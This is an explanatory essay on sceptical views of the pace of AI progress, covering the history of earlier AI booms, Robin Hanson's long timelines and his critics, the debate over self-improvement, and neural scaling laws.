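# Sceptical Views of the Pace of AI Progress: The Arguments For and Against

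## What do sceptics about the pace of AI progress claim?

Scepticism about the pace of AI progress is the view that AI is advancing more slowly or more narrowly than its promoters say, or that it will change the world less than they expect. Philosophers, mathematicians, economists and many AI researchers have held some version of it since the 1960s. Their reasons differ. One critic thinks that chatbots only imitate understanding. Another expects machines to match people at almost everything within ten years, and doubts only that hospitals and law courts will then change quickly.

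Much of the argument concerns human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly every mental task a person can, though writers define it differently. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the related term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

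### How present systems work, and how researchers measure them

Today's leading systems are large language models, programs that produce text, computer code and commands to other software one small piece at a time. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct piece slightly more probable.

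Reinforcement learning comes next. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin describes the kind that has improved coding most. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a computer checks each one, and the training strengthens whatever led to full or partial success. Finally, developers use more computing power when the model answers, by letting it write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies. These chains are hundreds or thousands of times longer than they were several years ago, mainly because people now give the models much bigger tasks.

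Much current scepticism starts from the difference between work that is easy to check automatically and work that is not. A computer program is easy to check because it either passes its tests or fails them. Decisions about how to run a company are harder to check, since their effects may take months to appear and even then nobody may know whether they were right.

Researchers compare systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark saturates when systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data and raise its score above its real ability. Even an uncontaminated score measures only capability, which is what a system can do under test conditions,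 and not how widely people use the system or what changes as a result.

As of December 2026, AI is very good at work whose answers can be checked. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) writes that this year AI found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software, and that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Since 2024, the length of software task that the best systems complete half the time, measured by how long skilled people need, has doubled every three to four months. AI is weaker at open-ended work. Wiblin reported in July that a Stockholm café managed by an AI started with $18,000 in the bank and had $2,000 left after two months.

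### Five separate claims

A sceptic about the pace of progress may be making any of these claims:

- Reported gains make AI look more able than it is.
- The remaining distance to human level is long.
- The current method will stall before it gets there.
- Economic and social effects will lag far behind capability.
- AI will not greatly speed up its own development.

A person can hold one of these claims and reject the rest. A health economist, for example, might trust the published scores, expect present methods to produce human-level AI within five years, and agree that AI will speed up AI research, yet still be sceptical about its economic effects. She may think that medicine will look much the same for twenty years, because regulators have to approve new tools, insurers have to settle who pays for mistakes, and hospitals have to reorganise around machines they do not yet trust.

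The complaint about inflated gains is a claim about the present. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argues in Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* that selling language models as "artificial intelligence" primes customers to believe in abilities the models lack. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues made a more fundamental criticism in 2021, calling the models "stochastic parrots" that produce fluent language by matching patterns, without understanding. Judgements of this kind can go out of date within months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) "slop" and said they would need another decade to work. Two months later, as Wiblin recounts, Karpathy tried newer ones and wrote that they were shaking his profession like an earthquake. Inflated scores also bear on the pace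 of progress only if the inflation has grown. If contamination added ten points to every year's scores, the scores would be too high but the rate of improvement would still be real.

Some sceptics argue that human-level AI is still a long way off. Scores don't settle this question, because they measure only the progress a field has already made. One well-known holder of this view is the economist Robin Hanson, who once estimated that human-level AI was centuries away.

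Sceptics can doubt that current methods will lead to human-level AI without thinking that it is far off. Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argues that models which generate text piece by piece can never reach human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of the world, sensory contact with it, and the capacity to plan. But he thinks another approach may get there fairly soon. According to Sarma and colleagues, he said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though he allowed that it could take much longer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts the present approach more thoroughly. He wrote in 2022 that deep learning, the family of methods built on large artificial neural networks to which language models belong, was hitting a wall. The computer scientist Cal Newport was blunter, writing in *Superintelligence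 is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI.

Events of the last year count against confident predictions of a stall. Useful agents arrived in late 2025, and as far as Wiblin could tell, they came without any progress on the supposed obstacles, such as world models or the ability to keep learning after training. More data, computing power and reinforcement learning were enough. This doesn't show that the same methods will reach human level, but it does show that the obstacles critics had named did not prevent useful agents for writing software.

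The leading sceptics about AI's economic effects are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. AI researchers seem to separate the question of economic effects from that of technical progress. In a 2023 survey of them by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of labour at 2116. Part of that 69-year gap probably reflects the wording of the questions, since the same survey found that rephrasing alone could move answers by a decade or more. Slow deployment would account for some of the rest.

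On self-improvement, sceptics dispute the most dramatic part of the promoters' case, that AI systems will take over AI research and build better systems, setting off a feedback loop. Wiblin, who is undecided, sets out the reasons for doubt. A company that replaced all its researchers with AI would still need computer chips to run experiments and train models, and it would run short of them sooner because many more researchers would want them. Problems also get harder as a field advances. One AI researcher told him that work that took a year of a doctorate a decade ago now takes an afternoon, largely thanks to shared code, yet this saving had only kept progress roughly constant. Sarma and colleagues call this the "persistent bottleneck" position, which they say allows for a decade or more between fully automated research and AI that far exceeds people in virtually every domain. Williams also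 leans this way, expecting self-improvement to be slower than its enthusiasts do.

In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and judged that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. Williams cites this against his own side. The finding is hard to reconcile with the view that AI contributes little to AI research, at least at Anthropic. But people who believe in bottlenecks can also accept a doubling. Wiblin's cautious case was that full automation might only double the rate of progress, while his less cautious case was a ten- or twentyfold increase. Few people on either side have said in advance whether a doubling counts as "greatly" speeding up progress.

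### The record of earlier booms

Sceptics of all five kinds appeal to history. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs by then. In 1960 he predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to replace people in every function inside organisations.

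In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared these promises with results. He found mostly early success followed by a stall in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. The chess program that Simon wrote with two colleagues lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. A geometry proof that one reviewer had praised as a discovery dated back to Pappus, around the year 300. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting good translations. Researchers called such work progress towards the goal, and Dreyfus replied that by this standard the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon.

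Dreyfus's explanation was that a chess player first notices that one part of the board looks promising and only then counts through the possible moves there, while a program of the time had to list possibilities from the start. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with each move ahead. He concluded that digital computers could handle some kinds of intelligent activity, but that the rest would need an entirely different sort of machine, for which the human brain was the only existing model.

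Funding for translation research in the United States dried up after a critical official report in 1966. In Britain, the main science funding council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess the whole field. His survey, the core of the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), blamed much of the disappointment on the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine the items in a program's store of knowledge grows explosively as the store grows, and soon cancels any benefit from a faster computer. Methods that worked on coloured blocks on a table therefore failed on anything larger. British academic confidence in AI collapsed and stayed low for almost a decade.

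Lighthill made another argument that sceptics still use. Respected scientists had written to him that machines might reach human-level general intelligence in the 1980s and exceed it by 2000. He responded by asking how earlier predictions of this kind had turned out. Forecasters now call this taking the outside view, which means predicting from the record of similar past cases. The inside view relies on details of the present case, such as how the systems work and what they have done recently.

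A larger boom came in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied hundreds of rules engineers had gathered from human specialists. Haigh describes the boom and its collapse in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. The computer maker DEC boasted that two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year, and Japan, Britain and the United States all started large public programmes. In 1984 Drew McDermott, a professor at Yale, warned colleagues of a possible "AI winter" in which every start-up would fail and funding would vanish. Something close to that had happened by the end of the decade. The technology worked in places, but few companies could afford to maintain it. By 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its own systems.

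This record is thinner than the usual story of repeated AI winters implies. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh points out that the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, when the first winter was supposedly at its worst. Lighthill's report hurt British laboratories, and American ones lost some easy military funding, but the field kept growing. That leaves one general bust, in the late 1980s. Haigh notes in another Communications of the ACM column that the dominant approaches from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics, whereas most current systems model the statistics of large bodies of data. The failure of hand-written rules is therefore weak evidence that language models will stall.

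The answer also depends on which past cases one picks. Ted Senator's *Implications for AI Research* compares the present boom with expert systems. One could instead choose computer graphics or databases, where forecasts from Simon's era also far exceeded what the technology could then do but where, as Haigh observes, later work met and then surpassed them. The comparison with expert systems is also loose commercially, because the AI industry was already taking in more than $50 billion a year by mid-2026. But it was also spending perhaps $600 billion a year on data centres and equipment, so a financial bust remains possible even if the technology keeps improving. The history gives good grounds for distrusting promised dates but much weaker grounds for expecting the method to fail.

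### Accepting the abilities, doubting the speed

Williams distinguishes between sceptics in a way that the list of claims does not. He begins with what he calls the "superintelligence perspective", which holds that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far better than the best people at virtually every mental task, and that those systems will transform the world soon after they arrive. Some critics reject this view by denying what AI can already do. They call the models fancy autocomplete, say the models can't do tasks that they already can or soon will, or declare that progress is about to stop.

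Williams leans towards "responsible AI scepticism". Its proponents accept that AI progress has been rapid and that machines could in principle match any human ability. But they expect self-improvement to be slower than enthusiasts predict, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and society to change more gradually. Williams places Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker in this group.

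Some people fit neither description well. LeCun, for example, can accept everything that language models do today and still think them a dead end. The distinction is still useful because different evidence counts against each kind of sceptic. A single proof or working program refutes someone who said that machines could not produce it. It is much weaker evidence against someone who expected machines to get there but thinks the consequences will take thirty years to arrive. Testing that view requires evidence about rates of change, which accumulates slowly.

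Williams concedes that he knows of no decisive sceptical argument, so a responsible sceptic has to allow that the enthusiasts may be right. Even the best sceptical arguments do not challenge the direction of AI progress, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about dates. Wiblin says people in the industry range from those who think superintelligence might arrive in 2028 to those who think it is 15 to 25 years away.

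## What was Robin Hanson's case for slow progress, and how has it fared?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gives dates far outside that range. He has said that human-level AI is at least a century away and may be several centuries away. He worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, first at the defence company Lockheed and then at NASA. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he traces his caution to a youthful mistake. As a physics student in 1983, he read about dramatic AI demonstrations, decided that machines must be close to outthinking people, and left for Silicon Valley. He now says that such demonstrations have come along every decade since 1950, and that people are bad at judging how far AI still has to go.

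Part of his case is an estimate of that distance, which he took from experienced researchers. The rest is an economic argument about how innovation happens and what it earns, which could hold even if the estimate is wrong, and vice versa.

### Asking veterans how far they had come

In the summer of 2012, Hanson went to a conference on probability in AI, a subject he had worked on two decades earlier. He was most impressed by a demonstration of a program that described simple videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of the sentences true and thought 7.9% described an important event in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) thought this was a good result for such a hard problem. It led him to ask how far AI had come in 20 years, compared with how far it still had to go.

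Hanson guessed that in the previous 20 years, the areas of AI that use probability had come 5 to 10% of the way from where they started to human-level ability. He had noticed no acceleration. A few other people at the conference with 20 years in the field roughly agreed. Over the next five years he put the same question to specialists he met at workshops and talks. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, lists their answers in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey*.

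| Subfield | Who answered, and when | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in AI | Conference attendees, 2012 | 5–10% | None |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | None |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | None |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | No answer |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | No answer |
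| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013; Henry Kautz, 2016 | Already past human level | No answer |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Faster |
| Early human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | Slower |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | Slower |
| No particular subfield | Margaret Boden, 2015 | 5% | No answer |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | Faster |
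| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | No answer |

Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that obeys many rules at once, such as a school timetable without clashes. Machines had long since overtaken people at it. Peter Norvig of Google, whose answer doesn't fit any column of the table, said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in 20 years, while deeper question answering still had far to go.

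Hanson calculated that if a subfield covers a fraction *f* of the distance to human level in 20 years and keeps up the same pace, it needs 20/*f* years in all. An answer of 10% implies 200 years, and 5% implies 400. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson therefore wrote that half of these subfields would need two to four centuries to reach human level. He expected a broadly capable AI to take longer still, since it would probably need human-level ability in most subfields. Two less typical answers were Cardie's 20% for language, which implies one century, and Dollar's figure for robotic grasping, which implies more than two thousand years.

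The sample was about fifteen people Hanson happened to meet, and only nine of them said anything about whether progress was speeding up. They also had to picture the human-level end of the scale for themselves. It's hard to believe that anyone can tell 5% of the way there from 10% when nobody has built human-level AI, yet an answer of 5% puts the date two centuries later than an answer of 10%.

Hanson guarded against one source of bias by asking about each subfield as researchers had conceived of it 20 years earlier. Someone who draws the boundaries afterwards can always find an area of spectacular progress, because later researchers name and organise their fields around the successes. His rule prevents this cherry-picking, but it also hides progress from outside the old boundaries. A researcher who has spent 20 years on hand-built models of analogy may accurately report that those models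 have come 5% of the way, while researchers elsewhere are working on a method that will handle analogies as a by-product.

### The larger survey of 2016

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) converts Hanson's answers into a single date and compares them with a larger survey. AI Impacts divided 20 years by the fraction of progress each person reported, then subtracted the 20 years already gone and the years between the answer and 2020. The median was 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. A single answer of 5% in 2012 gives exactly the same figure (400 − 20 − 8 = 372).

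The group had put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in 2016. Each named the area they had worked in longest, said how long they had worked there, and estimated how much of the gap between the area's state when they joined and roughly human-level ability had since been closed. AI Impacts excluded the few who thought their area had already reached that level, leaving 107 answers.

| Whose answers | People | Median years from 2020 | Implied year |
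|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal survey | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the area | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |

Hanson saw a draft of the comparison and pointed out that he had only asked people with at least 20 years' experience. Restricting the 2016 survey in the same way raises its median from 36 years to 142, but only eight respondents had that much experience, and the result is still less than half of Hanson's 372 years. Some of the remaining gap may reflect the choice of subfields, since Hanson's list included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, and nobody in the 2016 survey named either.

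AI Impacts offers two explanations for why veterans' answers imply later dates. Most of the progress may have been recent, in which case a veteran's average includes many slow early years that a newcomer never saw, and is a poor guide to the future. Or newcomers may be too easily impressed, in which case the veterans' average is the better guide. On balance the survey supports the first explanation, because two thirds of all respondents, and most of those with long experience, said that progress in their area was accelerating.

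The shorter figures are also inconsistent. Answers about broad areas, such as machine learning as a whole, implied a median of 32 years, while answers about narrow ones, such as robotics, implied 44. If human-level machine learning includes human-level performance in its parts, the whole should not arrive 12 years before the typical part. The respondents were probably giving impressions rather than measurements, which weakens the 36-year estimate as well as the 372-year one.

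AI Impacts also asked the 2016 group directly when machines would reach human level, and the median answer was again 2056. Hanson distrusts such direct questions. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that people thinking about something distant and abstract rely on simple theories and forget the messy details. He expects a researcher asked about AI in general to say 40 or 50 years, but to remember everything that still doesn't work when asked about the problems she has worked on for two decades. As evidence he cites surveys in which researchers gave much later dates for most people losing their jobs than for computers being able to do almost everything. The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues shows the same inconsistency.

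This is a fair criticism of direct forecasts, but it also applies to part of Hanson's own question. A veteran knows the last 20 years in detail but has no experience of the stretch between today's systems and human level, and the fraction she estimates depends on both.

### How much computing the estimate assumes

Critics have made a more basic objection, by working out what else would have to happen during those 372 years. Hanson's extrapolation assumes that progress continues at its current rate. In the 20 years that his respondents were judging, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. If every later period of 20 years is to bring the same progress under the same conditions, each of them needs its own thousandfold increase. The critics estimated the total in these steps:

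- World output grows at its historical 3.5% a year, and spending on the largest training run grows with it. Over 372 years this multiplies the money available by 1.035³⁷², or about 10⁵ in round numbers.
- The price of a given amount of computing falls tenfold every 7.7 years, as it has in the past. Since 372 divided by 7.7 is about 48, each dollar ends up buying 10⁴⁸ times as much.
- Multiplying the two gives about 10⁵³ times more computing for the largest training run.
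- GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that was the leading system when the critics wrote, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The largest run in the 2390s would therefore use 10⁷⁶.

The figure of 10⁷⁶ operations far exceeds any estimate of the computation involved in the evolution of animal and human brains. It also exceeds what ordinary computers running at the physical limit of efficiency could have done with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth. Evolution produced human intelligence, so the task cannot require that many operations.

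The critics don't expect computing to grow like this, and they say the result exceeds physical limits. They also left out the rising share of the economy that goes into AI, although computing in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year for a time. Including that would make the result more extreme. The same method gives about 10⁴³ operations for the veterans' figure of 142 years. The critics consider that number arguable but still very high. For the 36-year figure, the method gives only about 10²⁸.

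They say the result is absurd because Hanson measured progress on the wrong scale. Suppose someone invests $1 at 10% a year and wants $10 billion. After about 217 years she will have $1 billion, a tenth of her target. If she reasons as Hanson did, she will expect the whole process to take ten times as long, or 2,170 years. In fact she needs only another 24 years, because money growing at 10% a year multiplies tenfold in that time. She would have made a good forecast if she had counted tenfold increases instead of dollars. Going from $1 to $10 billion takes ten of them, and the first took about 24 years, so she would have predicted a total of about 240 years, which is about right.

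A researcher who said "5%" in 2012 may likewise have accurately described how little machines could do. The mistake would be Hanson's assumption that the remaining 95% would take nineteen times as long as the first 5%. If ability grows faster as the inputs multiply, the last 90% can take much less than nine times as long as the first 10%.

The investment example can't show that AI works this way, since its growth is exponential by assumption. Each thousandfold increase in computing may add the same small amount of ability, in which case Hanson's straight line is correct. The critics' best evidence against this comes from biology. Human brains contain less than ten times as much tissue as chimpanzee brains, and chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolutionary history had passed. Yet few people would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities had come 99% of the way to human level,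 or even 90%, because most of what people value in human intelligence arrived in the last small part of the process.

Language gives a more direct test, since Hanson has two estimates for it. At Cardie's rate of 20% in 20 years, language processing as people understood it in 1993 would now be 33% of the way to human level. At Kautz's rate, counting from 1996, it would be 15% of the way. The field then covered tasks such as translating, summarising and answering questions about a text. Language models now do all of these routinely, and people also use them to write software and prove theorems, so neither figure is believable. One subfield cannot refute a median, but progress in this one has extended to others on Hanson's list. The same models draw analogies, store knowledge and explain their answers in ordinary language, so these abilities did not depend on three separate subfields finishing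 their work.

### What Hanson could say in reply

The calculation about computing assumes that computing power matters to AI progress. Hanson could reply that AI has been short of ideas, and that even unlimited computing power would not have helped people who did not know what to run. Progress would then depend on the slow accumulation of ideas, and 372 years of it would not require an absurdly powerful computer.

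Hanson can't easily make this reply, because he has suggested that better algorithms come mostly from better hardware. He thought there may always be plenty of decent ideas, most of which nobody can explore until computers improve. The reply is also harder to defend now than it was in 2012, because so much of the recent improvement in language models came from more data and computing power.

Hanson could also accept that the requirement is enormous, and some of his writing on brain emulations (computer copies of individual human minds, which he calls "ems") suggests that he does. At present growth rates, the world economy would double about twenty times in three centuries. He wrote that if emulations arrive halfway through those doublings and the economy then doubles every month, the remaining ten would take ten months. He is evidently counting growth in inputs rather than calendar years.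 This is consistent, but he then has to explain how evolution managed with so much less. One possible answer is that evolution was extremely lucky, and that we don't notice because observers exist only on planets where it was. The critics doubt that this selection effect could hide so much difficulty, partly because similar mental abilities evolved independently in several kinds of animal.

A better defence relies on Hanson's condition, stated in the 2019 interview, that past progress is a guide only while the field keeps similar kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives. Large neural networks and the spending that followed them changed at least the tools and the incentives. Hanson can therefore say that his respondents described the AI of 1992 to 2012 correctly. But he would then have to give up the extrapolation, because a rate measured under the old tools and incentives is weak evidence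 about the rate under the new ones.

### Innovations for large pipes and small ones

Hanson's economic argument does not depend on anyone's sense of how far AI has to go. In *This AI boom will also bust* (2016), he compares an invention that makes every kind of pipe cheaper with one that saves money only on the very largest pipes. Most of the value of pipes lies in the countless small ones, so the gain from the first invention could be as large as everything the world spends on pipes. The second would produce dramatic demonstrations and attract the press, but it would be worth far less.

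Hanson thought deep learning, like an invention for large pipes, was useful mainly on a large scale. It worked best with a great deal of data and expensive specialists, but few business problems had enough data or could justify hiring the specialists. A computer scientist had told him that most firms that think they want advanced AI really need linear regression, the simplest standard way of fitting a trend, on cleaned-up data. When Hanson posted the remark on Twitter, it became his most popular tweet, and almost all the people who had seen such projects from the inside agreed. Managers following the fashion were pushing their staff to use deep learning on small problems that didn't suit it. Hanson thought the waste might be large enough to cancel the gains from the few big successes.

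Hanson was responding to a 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that 47% of American employment was at risk from computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. He argued that a technology able to do so much would create value equal to a substantial fraction of the world economy, and that the firms selling it would earn on the same scale. He saw no sign of this beginning. Even if self-driving vehicles displaced most drivers within a few decades, he argued, that would be within the historical range for automation. Ten more occupations of the same size would have to be automated in the same period to show that this time was different.

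Ten years later the essay looks half right. Nothing close to half of American jobs has disappeared, and Hanson's advice to look for revenue before believing in a revolution was sound. The bust he predicted has not come, although he said only "soon" and gave no date. His main premise is also out of date. The systems he described needed a separate dataset and team for each problem. A language model is already trained, and an office worker with no data and no statistics can ask it to draft a letter or tidy a spreadsheet. That makes it useful for small problems, which Hanson called small pipes. But some of the obstacles he listed do not depend on the size of the problem. A department may refuse to share its records, or a company may have to reorganise before it can act on better predictions.

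### The bet on GPT revenue

In 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, Hanson made a closely related bet that the GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. He lost. *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, drew forecasts from 362 people and resolved as "No". *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* puts OpenAI's revenue at $20 billion a year or more by early 2026.

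Hanson's lost bet is evidence mainly against the large-pipes argument. The bet was about revenue, which he had said was the evidence to watch, and a technology useful only for rare big problems should have earned less than the ceiling he chose. The loss is much weaker evidence against his long timeline. A billion dollars is about a hundred-thousandth of the world's yearly output, and a product can earn many times that without being near human level. Even someone who expected human-level AI in 2300 could comfortably have bet against him.

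### Many small steps

In the 2019 interview, Hanson puts most weight on a different claim, that innovation is rarely "lumpy". He means that progress comes mostly from small improvements, with an occasional larger one. He cites the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, which have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. He also notes that in every field, including mathematics, the few most-cited papers account for only a small fraction of all citations. He admits that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, was a lump, but says it was no bigger than others in 70 years of computing.

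Lumpiness determines how much warning there will be. Suppose that human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance is 0.5% every year, including next year, which Hanson agrees would be worth worrying about. If it depends on thousands of small improvements, it will take 200 years, give or take perhaps 10%, and the chance of it arriving next year is practically zero.

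Hanson first developed this argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk with whom he shared a blog. Yudkowsky feared that one AI system might improve itself so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world before anyone could respond. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, calls Hanson one of the best-informed critics of this idea and reproduces his description of it, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in software architecture and everything follows from that. Hanson thinks this unlikely because he sees the mind as many tools, each of limited use, with no single master principle to discover. Bergal (2019), one of the two interviewers, thought that Hanson's long timeline explained much of his disagreement with people who want more work on AI risk now.

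Events so far have supported Hanson on his specific disagreement with Yudkowsky. No small team has taken a commanding lead through a single insight. The leading models come from companies that spend billions of dollars and release a better version every few months. But steady progress can still be fast, and the length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every few months without any single leap. Steady progress makes a sudden arrival less likely, but the date remains uncertain. When the interviewers asked how close AI was, Hanson said the best source was people with long experience in the field, and that he would be very surprised if anyone with broad experience of AI thought it was almost there. The small-steps argument therefore bases its dates on the same kind of evidence as the 2012 estimate and has the same weaknesses.

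Hanson's view of intelligence as a collection of many limited tools has fared worse. He told the interviewers that he might change his mind if he saw big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is an obvious candidate. Almost all leading language models use some version of it, for tasks including translation, programming and mathematics. A defender of Hanson could reply that the transformer achieved little until thousands of engineers had improved the chips, the data and the training methods. The finished network may also contain a great many specialised tools that nobody designed and that emerged during training. Both descriptions fit the facts, so the transformer is weaker evidence against Hanson's view than it looks. It is stronger evidence against his practical conclusion that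 researchers would have to build the tools one at a time.

### Slow growth between rare jumps

Hanson expects AI to have large effects. He divides economic history into eras by their rate of growth. In his account, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged and about every thousand years when they farmed, and it has doubled about every fifteen years since industry took over. Changes between eras were rare, and each was quick compared with the era before it. Hanson expects another such change when machines can replace people.

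His reason is that a typical factory today produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. If factories could make everything they need, the whole economy could double in a few months. But factories need workers, and the human population takes decades to double. Human-level AI that is as cheap to rent as a worker would remove this limit. Hanson writes that the world would then change more in five years than it has in the last three hundred. He thinks brain emulations are slightly more likely than language models to reach that point first.

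This is compatible with his view that progress comes in small steps. On his reading of the research, human brains differ from those of chimpanzees by a set of modest improvements in watching and copying others and in controlling the hands and mouth. Together, these small steps led to a very large change by crossing a threshold, after which people could pass on what they learned and add to it. But the example also helps his critics, because if modest improvements can have enormous effects once they cross a threshold, equal steps in the past are a poor reason to expect equal steps in future.

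Hanson expects past trends to continue until the next jump comes. Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way* quotes his essay on earlier booms. In each boom, people announced that machines would put everyone out of work, but the actual rate of displacement stayed "pretty slow & steady". He would track progress by the automation of American jobs or by the share of the world's income that goes to AI. He points out that human workers earn far more than machines, machines earn more than computers, and computers earn far more than AI. AI's share has long been very low and has risen very slowly, and he says the time to worry is when it gets high.

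A speaker on *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast episode with the AI forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, notes that anyone who extrapolates the automated share of the economy, as Hanson likes to, will conclude that full automation is centuries off. This measure has the same weakness as the survey of veterans, because a low share is compatible with both slow and fast growth. The AI industry's revenue of more than $50 billion a year is about a twentieth of one percent of world output. That share would take a thousand years to reach half if it grew by a twentieth of a percentage point a year, but about ten years if it doubled every year.

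When GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were new, Hanson gave his median date for human-level AI as roughly 2150. That is some decades earlier than his survey implies, since even an answer of 10% in 2012 points to 2192. He also said he was pretty sure human-level AI would not come in the next thirty years, and that he would be happy to bet on it. *Updating my AI timelines*, whose author had moved to a median of about 2047, names Hanson as one of the few people who had not shortened their forecasts.

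The theory of eras also weakens the evidence he relies on for that date. If growth stays slow until machines can replace the last necessary workers, wages, employment and AI's share of income may look fairly normal until shortly before the jump. Those figures would then be much the same ten years before the jump as a hundred years before it.

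## Do scaling laws predict further gains or diminishing returns?

Hanson's critics assumed that more computing power brings more ability, but they had no formula for how much. The closest thing to one is a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a language model's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. Promoters cite scaling laws as a reason to expect continued progress, while sceptics cite them as evidence that progress will become unaffordable.

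### What the formula implies

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and measured how well each one predicted text it had not seen. A model gives a probability to every possible next token, or small piece of text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%, since e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

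As long as neither model size nor data held the models back, the loss fell as a power of the computing used in training:

loss = (*C*₀ / *C*)⁰·⁰⁵

Here *C* is the amount of computing and *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times the computing multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computing.

| Increase in computing | Loss that remains |
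|---|---|
| 2 times | 97% |
| 10 times | 89% |
| 70 times | 81% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% |

The relation held as training compute grew by eight orders of magnitude, and it hardly depended on the model's shape. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the upper end of that range, though they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

The advice from Kaplan's team on how to use computing power held up less well. They thought that most of it should go into larger models, and that a model eight times the size needed only about five times the data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that size and data should grow equally. To test this, they built Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. It beat DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter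 Gopher on a wide range of tasks with the same computing budget, because it had learned from four times as much text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan's team had gone wrong by extrapolating from the early part of unfinished training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other groups have since confirmed the roughly equal split.

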